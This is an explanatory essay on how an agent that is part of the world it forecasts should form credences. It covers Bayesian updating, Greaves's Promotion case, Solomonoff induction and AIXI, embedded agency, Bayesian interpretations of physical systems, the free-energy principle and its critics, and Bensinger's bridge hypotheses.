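# Probabilistic judgement by an agent that is part of the world it forecasts

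## The outside observer in standard theories of belief

Philosophers and computer scientists use probability theory to describe how confident an agent, whether a person or a machine, should be in its beliefs and how that confidence should change as it learns. The agent's *credence* in a proposition is its degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard theory mostly assumes that the agent observes the world from outside, so that forming credences about the facts does not change those facts. This assumption is harmless for many questions. But a credence is held in a brain or a machine's memory, where it has causes and effects, so an agent that tries to forecast the whole world must also account for its own forecast.

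### Credence, updating and accuracy

Take a weather forecaster who on Monday evening has credence 0.3 in rain on Tuesday. That is her *prior*, the credence she has before some new piece of evidence. She then sees the barometer fall. In her experience the barometer falls on 80 per cent of the evenings before a wet day and on 20 per cent of the evenings before a dry one. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her credence in each possibility by how probable that possibility made the evidence, and then to rescale so that her credences add up to 1:

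P(rain | fall) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The result is her *posterior*, which serves as the prior for whatever she learns next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare this scheme to deductive logic. The axioms of probability correspond to the axioms of logic, Bayes' rule to the rule for inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B", and the prior to the special assumptions a subject needs.

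On Tuesday night the forecaster can score her forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0, so lower is better. Her credence of 0.63 in rain scores about 0.14 if it rained and about 0.40 if it stayed dry. Suppose she had announced 0.9 instead, to sound decisive. Given her credence of 0.63, she should have expected 0.9 to score about 0.31 and 0.63 to score about 0.23. In general, if her credence is p and she announces q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. A measure of accuracy with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

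The algebra keeps p constant while q varies. For rain that is right, since no announcement makes a cloud more likely to burst.

### The pure observer and the fixed point

The forecaster's belief does not influence the fact it is about, and her holding the belief is not evidence for or against that fact. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), calls such an agent a "pure observer"; "outside observer" means the same thing. The second condition rules out more than the first. Some illnesses cause a sense of dread before any other symptom. A patient's high credence that something is wrong with him does not make him ill, but it gives him and any doctor who hears of it reason to take the possibility of illness more seriously.

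Greaves's Promotion case violates the condition about influence. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss favours people who seem unsure of themselves. Alice is bad at pretending, so her real credence shows. Her chance of getting the promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will get it.

If the agent starts with a credence of 0.8, the chance of the event is 0.2. When she lowers her credence to 0.2 to match, the chance rises to 0.8. If she keeps moving to the previous chance, she will keep swinging between the two figures. The only credence that equals the resulting chance is 1/2, the solution of x = 1 − x. Such a credence is a *fixed point*, meaning that it remains correct in the agent's own view once she takes into account that she holds it. If f(x) is the chance of the event when the agent's credence is x, a fixed point is any x for which f(x) = x.

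Alice knows exactly how her boss decides, so more evidence about him would not change her credence of 1/2, even though a credence of 1/2 ordinarily suggests that someone has little evidence. Her credence reflects a balance between her state of mind and his response to it. Before she settled on a credence, there was no chance of promotion for her to discover.

A credence of 1/2 also gives Alice the best expected Brier score. If she holds x, her expected score is (1 − x)³ + x³, or 1 − 3x + 3x², which has its minimum of 0.25 at x = 1/2. The two standards can disagree in other cases, including one from Greaves in which an agent can become more accurate on many questions by holding a plainly false credence on one.

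*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of what goes wrong when a theory of rational agents has to cover agents inside the world, illustrates the difficulty without numbers. A mapmaker has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see her map and build so as to disprove it. Any route she draws will therefore be wrong. Alice avoids this problem because credences come in degrees and her chance varies smoothly with her credence, whereas the mapmaker must commit to one line.

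### The universal distribution and AIXI

Even the theory that makes the fewest other assumptions, Ray Solomonoff's, assumes an outside observer. In everyday Bayesian work, the modeller chooses which hypotheses to consider. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the proposal to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to keep the simplest. Solomonoff's *universal distribution* keeps every theory that fits and gives more weight to the simple ones.

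The construction starts from a universal machine, one that can run any program, and feeds it the results of coin flips as if they were a program. A given program ten bits long turns up with probability 1 in 1,024, and one of twenty bits with probability of about one in a million. The probability of a string x is then the total weight of the programs p whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

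where |p| is the length of the program in bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, recall an equivalent definition, on which M is a weighted mixture of all *lower semicomputable* hypotheses. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach its values from below, without ever being able to tell how far it still has to go. (The hypotheses are also slightly odd as probabilities, since some programs stop printing at some point and the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1.)

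The scheme has strong guarantees despite being so permissive. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Leike and Hutter bound the number of errors by E + O(√E), where E is the number made by a predictor that knew the process from the start. These guarantees hold because a hypothesis with prior weight w contributes at least w times its own probability to the mixture, so the mixture's log probability is never more than log(1/w) below that of the hypothesis. For a hypothesis of weight 1/1,024, the total shortfall is at most ten bits, however long the sequence runs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the log(1/w) bound holds even if every hypothesis in the mixture is false.

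Solomonoff's scheme only predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter joined it to a planner, and called the resulting agent AIXI. Agent and environment take turns. At step t the agent sends an action aₜ and receives a *percept* eₜ, made up of an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it uses a universal mixture over all the lower semicomputable ones:

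ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here ν runs over the environments and w(ν) is the prior weight of each. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward. To calculate this for each action, it averages over the percepts the action might bring, assumes it will then take the best next action, averages again, and so on to the end of its horizon. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

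The double bar in AIXI's notation expresses the outside view. Percepts appear to the left of the bar and have probabilities, while actions appear to the right as inputs and have none. Leike and Hutter note that an environment in this sense is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. AIXI has credences about what it will see if it takes given actions, but no credences about which actions it will take.

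Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the set-up with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" on similar grounds. Its actions adapt to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the fixed rule that maps histories to actions.

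AIXI's actions change what happens, so it is not a spectator. It still resembles Greaves's pure observer in that, once its actions are fixed, its credences make no difference to the percepts that any environment in the class produces. Alice's boss responds to her credence itself, so AIXI's model cannot represent him unless the credence is output as an action.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

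Bayesian learning requires that the true process should be among the agent's hypotheses, with positive prior weight, a condition that is easy to overlook when the hypothesis class is this large. Machine learning researchers call this realisability. Game theorists, following Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993), say that the prior contains a *grain of truth*.

With several agents the condition is hard to meet, because each agent is part of what the others have to learn. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small case where it is met. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player assumes that the other follows a policy from a family in which a player cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects,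 whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The family includes a policy that never defects first. The best reply to any such belief is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That reply is also in the family, so each player's beliefs allow for what the other actually does, and the two settle into an equilibrium.

Adding tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, puts the best reply outside the family, so the grain of truth is lost. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it reasons about. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that research after 1993 produced mostly impossibility results, and that a solution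 for a large class of policies came only after "reflective oracles" were invented in 2015. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that consult them, and that answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

AIXI is an extreme case of the same pattern. Its mixture over hypotheses, ξ, is lower semicomputable and so belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, but choosing an action takes AIXI outside that class. To find the action with the highest value, AIXI has to determine whether two actions tie, which is much harder than breaking the tie. Partly for this reason, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, on its usual definition, is not even *limit computable*, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses about its actions that eventually settles on the right answer. A version that allows actions slightly below the best is limit computable, though still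 not computable.

AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains AIXI itself, or a second AIXI as an opponent. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, think this misses something essential, since a real agent cannot be more powerful than the environment it inhabits. They give a simple example of an environment that the hypothesis class leaves out, one that works out which next bit the predictor considers less likely and outputs that bit. A real predictor could face such an environment. This is Promotion played against a machine, and the only stable credence is again 1/2. More computing power does not help by itself. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that, to never get stuck even when one of its hypotheses does, a predictor needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program will ever stop. Such an oracle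 answers questions only about machines that lack one, so the predictor becomes more powerful but its hypotheses still cover only machines without an oracle.

Nobody has shown that AIXI would forecast badly in a world outside its class, and the bound on its predictive loss against any computable predictor holds there too. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, but say "we don't know" whether AIXI would also *act* well without a grain of truth, because the existing optimality results for its actions all assume one. They object that AIXI defines rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about, while an agent much smaller than its world faces some problems of a different kind. They don't object that nobody can run AIXI, since a theory may be worth having for what it explains. Rob Bensinger says much the same in his 2014 essay *The Problem with AIXI*. A computable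 approximation of AIXI would be a physical object. Its surroundings would affect it in ways that bypass its sensors, and it would have effects that it never chose, but it would still reason as if only sensory bits and action bits could pass between itself and everything else.

### Four differences, and several names for them

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an *embedded agent*, meaning that she is inside the world she is trying to affect. They list four differences between the two.

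Emmy has no well-defined channels for input and output. Alexei interacts with the game only through his screen and controller, whereas Emmy warms the room she sits in and may show her confidence in her face, as Alice does. A large enough world may even contain copies of Emmy, who act as she does even though no signal passes between them.

Emmy is smaller than her environment. An exact model of her world would include an exact model of Emmy, which alone would be as big as she is. She therefore cannot store even one complete hypothesis about her world, but Bayes' rule starts with a set of them and shifts probability among them.

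Alexei acts on his environment from outside it, so his own thinking is not part of the problem he has to solve. Emmy is part of her environment, and she can reason about herself and improve herself. Her choice of action is one more fact about that environment, and she may know it before she acts. If she is certain that she will not take some action, the usual formula for the probability of a result given that action requires her to divide zero by zero.

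An agent that is part of the world it forecasts is made of parts, which consist of the same material as the things around it. This is why it can study and alter itself. But its parts can pursue conflicting goals, so it also has to worry about threats from within.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four difficulties overlap. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and the agent then lacks well-defined input and output channels. Their list surveys difficulties rather than giving a definition, and formal work has tended to address one part of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that can run any algorithm, and the agent as one of the algorithms it runs.

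In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed "space-time embedded intelligence", in which, at the extreme, the agent is nothing but a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the proposal's measure of an agent depends on an imagined designer who looks at reality from outside and decides what to put in it, which reintroduces the outside observer. Around 2014 Bensinger and others were using "Cartesian" for models with a sharp line between agent and world, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. They called the project of doing without that line *naturalised induction*, which means learning from evidence in a way that treats the learner's own computation as a process in the world. Such a learner also needs a bridge hypothesis, which links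 its experience to particular physical states.

"Embedded" became the usual word for agents that are part of their world with Demski and Garrabrant's survey, which calls the contrasting agents "dualistic". Pace and Noosphere89, in *Embedded Agency*, an encyclopaedia entry with the same title as the survey, say that ordinary Bayesianism is one of the theories that tacitly separate the agent from what its beliefs are about. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call the older picture "decoupled" and use "universe" to mean the environment together with the agent's own policy. Their agents have credences about both the environment and that policy. Hutter, who proposed AIXI, co-wrote both this paper and the one that calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, so the criticism now also comes from people who work on the theory.

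A *dualist model* keeps the agent and its environment separate, connected only by fixed input and output channels. Belief–credence dualism, despite its similar name, is a thesis in epistemology about the agent's mental states, and it leaves open whether the agent is part of the world. It holds that outright belief and credence are distinct states, neither of which reduces to the other. For example, someone can have credence 0.999 that her lottery ticket will lose without outright believing that it will.

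Mind–body dualism, the view that minds are not physical things, neither implies dualism about models nor follows from it. A programmer who thinks that minds are entirely physical may still write down AIXI's equation without hesitation. Descartes thought that mind and body act on each other, so an immaterial soul that was confident of promotion could make its body look confident, which would hurt its chances just as it hurts Alice's.

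## The case that a credence is a physical event

Alice's boss judges her by how confident she really is, whatever she tells him. When a forecaster with credence 0.63 announces 0.9, her listeners respond to the 0.9. People would use the word "credence" to describe both cases, but it covers four different things, and not all of them can affect anyone.

The word "credence" can mean a number paired with a proposition, such as 0.63 and "it will rain on Tuesday". That pair is abstract, so it has no location, and two forecasters can share it. The word can also mean the state of a forecaster's brain or memory chip that makes it true that she has that credence. It can mean the event of her coming to hold it, such as when she looked at the barometer on Monday evening. It can also mean her announcement of it, as a sentence, a figure on a website or a bet. The state may last for days after the event,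 even while she sleeps, and she may never announce it. The case for treating credences as part of the world rests mainly on the state, because the event brings it about and an honest announcement reports it.

A credence can be a physical state without its number being an objective chance. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) describes someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. Once that is decided, the objective chance of heads on the second toss is 0 or 1. For a bystander who knows the set-up but not the result, the *evidential probability* of heads, the degree to which her evidence supports it, is 1/2. Her actual credence is a psychological matter and could be anything. If it is 1/2, that credence is a definite state in her head, but the coin's chance of landing heads is still 0 or 1. There may also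 be a chance that she would end up in that state, perhaps 0.99 if she is sensible, but this is different from the chance of heads.

The argument that an agent's credences belong to the world it forecasts has three premises:

1. Every credal state is a state of some brain or machine.
2. States of brains and machines have causes and effects.
3. The world that the agent is forecasting contains that brain or machine.

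It follows that the agent's credences are among the facts it is forecasting, and that cause and effect connect them to other facts.

The conclusion does not mean that every credence is about itself. Buchanan and Dogramaci use the philosopher John Perry's distinction between what a belief is *about* and what it *concerns*, where a belief concerns anything that helps to make it true or false. Two children in different time zones both believe it is noon, and only one is right. Whether each child is right depends on the child's time zone, though neither has ever thought about time zones. Similarly, Alice's credence is about a promotion, but whether she gets the promotion depends partly on what is going on in her own head.

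### Whether a credence is a state of a brain or machine

Some philosophers would reject the first premise. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) discusses the view that credences are theoretical posits. On this view, an observer assigns numbers to a person to explain her behaviour, and no mental state need correspond to each number. Philosophers often associate this view with Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the subjective theory of probability in the 1920s and 1930s. Lennertz doubts that either of them held it. They may have thought that credences were real mental states that should be understood through behaviour.

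On the betting definition, a person has credence 0.8 in rain if 80 cents is the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. According to Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, de Finetti held that credences reduce to such betting behaviour, while Ramsey used bets to measure credences and described the degree of a belief as "a causal property of it".

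If credences are posits, the first premise is false as stated, but the argument needs only a small change. The person who would pay 80 cents is a physical thing with a tendency to act in a certain way. Past events gave her that tendency, and it affects what she does next. If we replace "credal state" with "whatever makes it right to assign her that credence", the reasoning still holds, though the credence may not correspond to any particular part of the brain.

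The posit view also has problems. Jackson recounts a case from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek in which a Zen monk looks across a valley at Mount Everest. He is confident that it is Everest and not K2, but he has no preferences and so will not bet on anything. He seems to have credences that no pattern of choices reveals. Choices can also give a false picture of a person's credences. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid brushing one off a desk. Jackson reports that many philosophers now treat credence as much the same as ordinary confidence, a state of actual people that can be vague and even inconsistent.

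That makes the first premise easier to accept, but it also limits what the premise covers. Earlier writers often used credences to model ideally rational agents, and it was unclear how far they meant to describe real people. An ideal agent that exists only as an equation, as AIXI does, has no brain, so its credences can't be brain states. The argument applies to such an agent only once somebody builds a version of it.

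A different view holds that credences are beliefs about probability. Lennertz takes an example from Jason Konek in which Amy has credence 0.5 that her package has arrived. Most Bayesians treat the 0.5 as part of Amy's attitude, so that she half-believes that the package has arrived. Buchanan and Dogramaci treat it as part of the content of her belief, so that she simply believes that there is a 50 per cent evidential probability that the package has arrived. One attraction of this view is that it makes sense of complicated thoughts. Amy might think that delivery is 50 per cent likely if the postman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost the package. That looks like a belief with a complicated content, and is hard to describe as a degree of confidence in any one proposition.

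None of this undermines the first premise, since a belief about probability is as plausibly a brain state as a degree of confidence is. The premise is also compatible with the remaining view Lennertz describes, that credences are a basic kind of mental state. He notes that they could be irreducible to other mental states and still reduce to brain states.

An objection to the belief view supports the physical picture. Suppose Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She knows the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she has not worked out which. Her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. Yet she does not believe that the evidential probability is 0.5, because she knows that her evidence determines whether the package has arrived. Her credence therefore seems not to be a belief about evidential probability.

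Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* the 50 per cent figure without believing it, just as an engineer may accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while believing that Einstein's are correct. We can then say either that this acceptance is her credence, or that she has no such credence and only acts as if she did.

Amy could work out in a minute whether the package has arrived. Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in rotation, and 82,589,933 is one more than a multiple of 4, so 2^82,589,933 ends in 2 and the prime, 2^82,589,933 − 1, ends in 1, which means the package has arrived. When she works this out, her credence goes from 0.5 to 1 although she has received no new evidence. Her credence therefore depends on how many steps of reasoning her brain has carried out as well as on her evidence. Whether her earlier state was a belief, an acceptance or something else, it explained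 why she would have phoned a neighbour to look on the porch, and a process in her head ended it.

### Causes, effects and the scope of a forecast

Few people deny that brain states and memory states have causes and effects, but it is less obvious that a credence has its effects *because* it is a credence. A memory chip storing a weather forecast warms the air around it, and a physicist could predict the heat without knowing what the stored figures mean. Alice's boss, by contrast, responds to her confidence in a particular claim. Someone predicting his decision needs to know what that claim is, or to have a physical description of both people detailed enough to make that knowledge unnecessary.

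The monk's case shows that the second premise requires little. Light from Everest caused his credence, and the credence presumably affects what he thinks next, but it has no effect on Everest. A credence can therefore have causes and effects without changing the fact it is about, and whether it does change that fact has to be decided case by case. Its causes also matter because they may give the agent evidence about how much to trust it.

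Whether the third premise is true depends on what the agent is forecasting. A forecaster who considers only whether Tuesday will be wet or dry has two possibilities, and she makes no mistake by leaving her brain out of both. Alexei's video game does not contain Alexei, so the premise is false of him as long as he wants to predict only the game. The premise is true of any agent that tries to forecast everything. It also matters to agents that forecast less, whenever what they forecast depends on their own state, and Alice is in this position with just one proposition.

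The first premise is stronger than necessary. The argument requires only that credences be states of something that has causes and effects in the world being forecast, and an immaterial soul of the kind Descartes described would meet that condition.

### Reading beliefs into a counter

If credences are states of brains and machines, something must distinguish those states from all the others. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) offers a precise test. It applies to a *machine*, which has a set of internal states and a possibly random rule for how each input changes the state. An *interpretation map* assigns each state y a probability distribution over some hypotheses, where ψ(h | y) is the credence in hypothesis h. A model gives the probability φ(s | h) of each input s if h is true.

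The reading is consistent if the following holds whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′:

ψ(h | y) · φ(s | h) = P(s | y) · ψ(h | y′)

Here P(s | y) is the overall probability of the input, which comes from adding up the left-hand side over all the hypotheses. Dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule, with the prior on one side and the posterior on the other. But nothing in the machine has to calculate the posterior. The machine only has to move into a state to which the map assigns the right distribution. (The equation is for hypotheses that stay fixed, such as the bias of a coin. Virgo and colleagues also give a version for facts that change over time.)

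One example is a counter that stores two whole numbers, starting at (1, 1). It adds one to the first number whenever a coin lands heads and one to the second whenever the coin lands tails. If b is the coin's unknown chance of heads, the map assigns state (i, j) a probability density over b proportional to b^(i−1) · (1 − b)^(j−1), which is a Beta distribution. At (1, 1) the density is flat, so every value of b is equally likely.

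After three heads and one tail the counter is at (4, 2), and the density is 20b³(1 − b). The credence in heads on the next toss is the average of b, which for a Beta distribution is i / (i + j), here 4/6. If the coin lands heads again, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by b and divides it by 4/6, which gives 30b⁴(1 − b). The map assigns this same density to (5, 2), the state the counter moves into. Although the counter only adds one, the same check works for either input at every state, so the reading is consistent.

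The same counter has other consistent readings. Virgo and colleagues describe a simpler machine that keeps only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. They read it as inferring which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. If the two coins start out equally likely, each extra head multiplies the odds on the first coin by three. A lead of two heads therefore makes the odds 9 to 1, which is a credence of 0.9 in the first coin, and the credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. This reading also applies to the two-number counter, because the two counts determine the difference between them.

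| Tosses so far | State of the counter | Credence in heads next, if any bias is possible | Credence in heads next, if only two coins are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | (4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 6 heads, 2 tails | (7, 3) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 30 heads, 28 tails | (31, 29) | 0.52 | 0.70 |

After 58 tosses, the counter has nearly concluded, on one reading, that the coin is roughly fair. On the other reading, it is certain that the coin is heavily biased, and 90 per cent confident that the bias is towards heads. Both readings obey Bayes' rule at every step, and Virgo and colleagues say that nothing in the machine's internal workings can show which is correct. The state (31, 29) is a definite physical fact with definite causes and effects, but something else has to settle which credence it is.

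A consistent reading can also be badly wrong about the world. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the Beta reading stays close to 0.5 forever, because its model treats each toss as independent of the last. Virgo and colleagues allow this on purpose, since people can also reason correctly from false assumptions.

### Readings that come too cheaply

The test is also very easy to pass. Even a machine that stays in one state whatever happens to it, as a stone roughly does, can pass. Suppose we read that state as certainty that some coin is fair. The left-hand side of the equation is then 1 × φ(s | h) and the right-hand side is φ(s | h) × 1, so the reading is consistent for every input. We could equally read the state as certainty that the coin lands heads nine times in ten. Adding rival hypotheses makes no difference if they start with credence zero, because Bayes' rule never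 raises a credence from zero.

Requiring the credences to differ from one state to another would exclude the stone without excluding a person who will always be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, since her other credences change. But the requirement excludes too much. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite machine has some chance, however small, of going from any state to any other on any input, its beliefs never change on any reading. Electrical noise may give every pattern of bits in a real memory chip some minute chance of turning into any other, so the requirement, taken strictly, would exclude a counter built from such chips along with the stone. A usable test would have to accept approximate agreement with Bayes' rule. Virgo and colleagues expect that such a condition exists, but they leave it to later work.

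The test is too lenient when a reading assigns probability zero to an input that then arrives. Bayes' rule does not specify a posterior in that case, so the machine can go into any state, even at random, and still pass. A reading that assigns probability zero to many inputs is therefore hard to refute. Virgo and colleagues mention possible repairs, such as leaving some of the machine's states uninterpreted.

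Facts outside the machine could also settle which interpretation of it is correct. In a footnote, Virgo and colleagues suggest that a designer may have intended one interpretation or evolution may have selected for it. This would distinguish a statistician's counter from a stone, but an identical counter that formed by accident would then have no credences.

One could instead look at what the machine does with its states, as Ramsey would have advised. For example, the counter could be connected to a device that buys tickets paying a dollar if the next toss is heads. The two-coin reading fits if the device pays up to 70 cents at (31, 29), and the Beta reading fits if it pays only up to 52 cents. Virgo and colleagues restrict their account to machines that receive inputs and do not act, so it cannot yet use this evidence. Even if it could, the monk would make no bets for the observer to interpret.

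### The free-energy principle and its critics

Another way to choose a reading is to take it from the machine's real surroundings, as researchers who follow the neuroscientist Karl Friston do. They make a very general claim about which systems have beliefs. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) summarises the free energy principle as the claim that one can interpret any self-organising system with a certain kind of statistical boundary as performing Bayesian inference about its environment.

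The argument divides the world into internal states, external states, and the sensory and active states between them. In an animal, retinal activity would be a sensory state and eye movements would be active states. The states in between form a *Markov blanket* if, once their values are known, the internal and external states carry no further information about each other. The argument then links the system's average motion to variational free energy, an upper limit on how surprising the observed states are according to a model of the environment. If the internal states tend to move in ways that reduce free energy, they behave as though they were updating beliefs approximately by Bayes' rule.

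Virgo and colleagues work out what the interpretation map would be. It takes an internal state to the sensory state that accompanies it on average, and then to the external state that accompanies that sensory state on average. The internal state counts as a belief centred on that external state. A stone whose core warms and cools with the weather might therefore have beliefs about the air temperature, if its surface formed a blanket. Because the map comes from the true long-run statistics of the system and its surroundings, the approach has to assume that those statistics are stable. Virgo and colleagues' own account does not need this assumption, because it allows a machine's beliefs to be consistent and still be unrelated to its actual environment.

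Aguilera and colleagues tested the argument on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, linear ones with weak connections and random noise. They found that dividing a system into inside, outside and interface does not guarantee a blanket. Even when internal and external states influence each other only through the interface, they can be correlated in ways the interface does not account for, because effects circulate round the loop over time. The conditions the principle requires held only when agent and environment affected each other symmetrically, which is not what one expects of living things. A map between internal and external states often exists in these systems without a blanket, so its existence is weak evidence of belief.

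They also found that the average motion is a poor guide to what a particular system does. In a simulation with two internal variables, two external variables, one sensory variable and one active one, the path derived from the free-energy account drifted away from the true path like a random walk, even when they made the noise very small. In another example, the true motion spiralled in towards a resting point while the averaged motion pointed away from it. For weak connections, the two descriptions agreed only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. So even in these simple systems, the account described behaviour correctly only for an agent that meets half of Greaves's definition of a pure observer.

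Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, raise objections to an earlier derivation of the same claim, but add that these do not affect models which assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy. So a Markov blanket may not be enough to give a bacterium beliefs, but a modeller can still describe a brain as an approximate Bayesian reasoner and test the description against data.

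Defenders have replied that Markov blankets are more common than these results suggest. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) appeals to "weak" Markov blankets in systems with many sparsely connected parts, and holds that nearly all systems acquire them as the number of dimensions grows. If that is right, the principle applies very widely, but having a blanket does little to distinguish a brain from a stone.

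Another group of critics objects to treating the blanket as a thing in the world. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a feature of statistical models that shows which variables a modeller can ignore once she knows certain others. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) compare them to the contour lines on a map, and complain that Friston's followers now treat them as the mountains themselves. They trace the change to a simulation Friston published in 2013, of particles clumping together in a fluid. He chose the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, and the blanket then surrounded them like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the forces acted only at short range, and point out that a different threshold for counting particles as connected would have changed the network from which he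 derived the blanket.

They also give a case in which using the method puts the boundary in the wrong place. In Pearl's models, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose a patient's brain sends a command to the nerves in her spine that make her leg kick. A doctor's hammer can set off the same nerves, so it is another cause of the command's effect and belongs to the command's blanket. Under Friston's scheme, the hammer therefore counts as one of the patient's sensory states. A more detailed model would put tendons and nerve signals between the hammer and the spine and so move the boundary, so its position depends on the modeller's choices.

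Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that blankets are used in two different projects. The first is to work out what model of the environment an organism uses, and blankets are a harmless tool for this. The second is to find where the organism ends, which requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, questions the distinction, arguing that scientists may treat all such models as instruments. A commentary called *There is no “inference within a model”* goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that the second project is not viable even for someone who regards blankets as useful fictions.

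*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), another commentary, puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", and the beholders include the agents themselves. To work out what its actions do, an agent needs a causal model of its own boundary as well as of the world beyond it. When the patient's leg jerks, she has to decide whether she kicked or the hammer made her kick, and she can't tell just from knowing which movements usually go with which sensations.

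## Connecting experience to a physical world that contains the observer

A Solomonoff predictor receives a string of symbols and assigns probabilities to the next one. It does not start with the idea that it lives in a physical world. A physical theory describes particles or fields, but its equations do not pick out the next symbol that a particular camera will send to a particular machine. To test the theory against its own inputs, a reasoner therefore also needs a claim about which physical states those inputs are. Rob Bensinger called this claim a *bridge hypothesis*.

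### Cai and the coloured tiles

Bensinger's main example is an imaginary machine, Cai, which sees colours in groups of four. The first group is cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. The second is cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow. The third is cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta. The fourth repeats the second, and Cai has to predict the fifth.

Cai supposes that its world is a three-by-three grid of tiles, each black, white or grey, and that Cai is the black tile in the middle. Fixed laws determine each tile's next shade from the present shades of the tiles beside it. Cai also supposes that each group of four colours represents the tiles below, to the left of, above and to the right of Cai, in that order.

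On the simplest bridge hypothesis, cyan means black, yellow means white and magenta means grey. The tile below Cai has been black all along, the tile on its left has been white, and the tile on its right has alternated between grey and white. The laws must be complicated enough to produce this pattern. Cai could simplify the laws by complicating the bridge. For instance, the tile on the right might have stayed grey while Cai's sense of that side switched between magenta and yellow. Bensinger gives two full hypotheses, one with the simpler bridge and one with the simpler laws. Both fit all sixteen colours, but they make different predictions about what Cai will see next.

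Cai needs a prior that weighs the simplicity of the physical laws and the bridge together. If Cai always preferred simple laws and allowed any bridge, however complicated, the whole universe could be a single apricot, with a separate link from each of its atoms to some complex experience. Always preferring simple bridges would lead Cai to conclude that the world consists of objects exactly like Cai's own sensations, since that hypothesis has the simplest bridge. Bensinger does not supply a prior that
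 avoids both problems, and he considers it an open question how bridge hypotheses should work even in principle.

Cai's designers could build in one bridge rule and make it impossible for Cai to doubt it, but Cai would then be certain of a rule that they are unsure of themselves. For example, a machine that examines its own chips under a microscope might find that each part is at either a high or a low voltage. It would still have to work out whether it registers a high voltage internally as a 1 or as a 0, and a repair might reverse the answer.

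### A machine that cannot foresee its own end

Bensinger objects that an agent on the standard model, such as AIXI, can consider any program that its environment might be running, but that all its hypotheses are about which bit will arrive next. If an anvil fell on a robot that reasoned this way, the anvil would smash the hardware that would have read the next bit. None of the robot's hypotheses allows for this, or for a pill that rewrites its memories.

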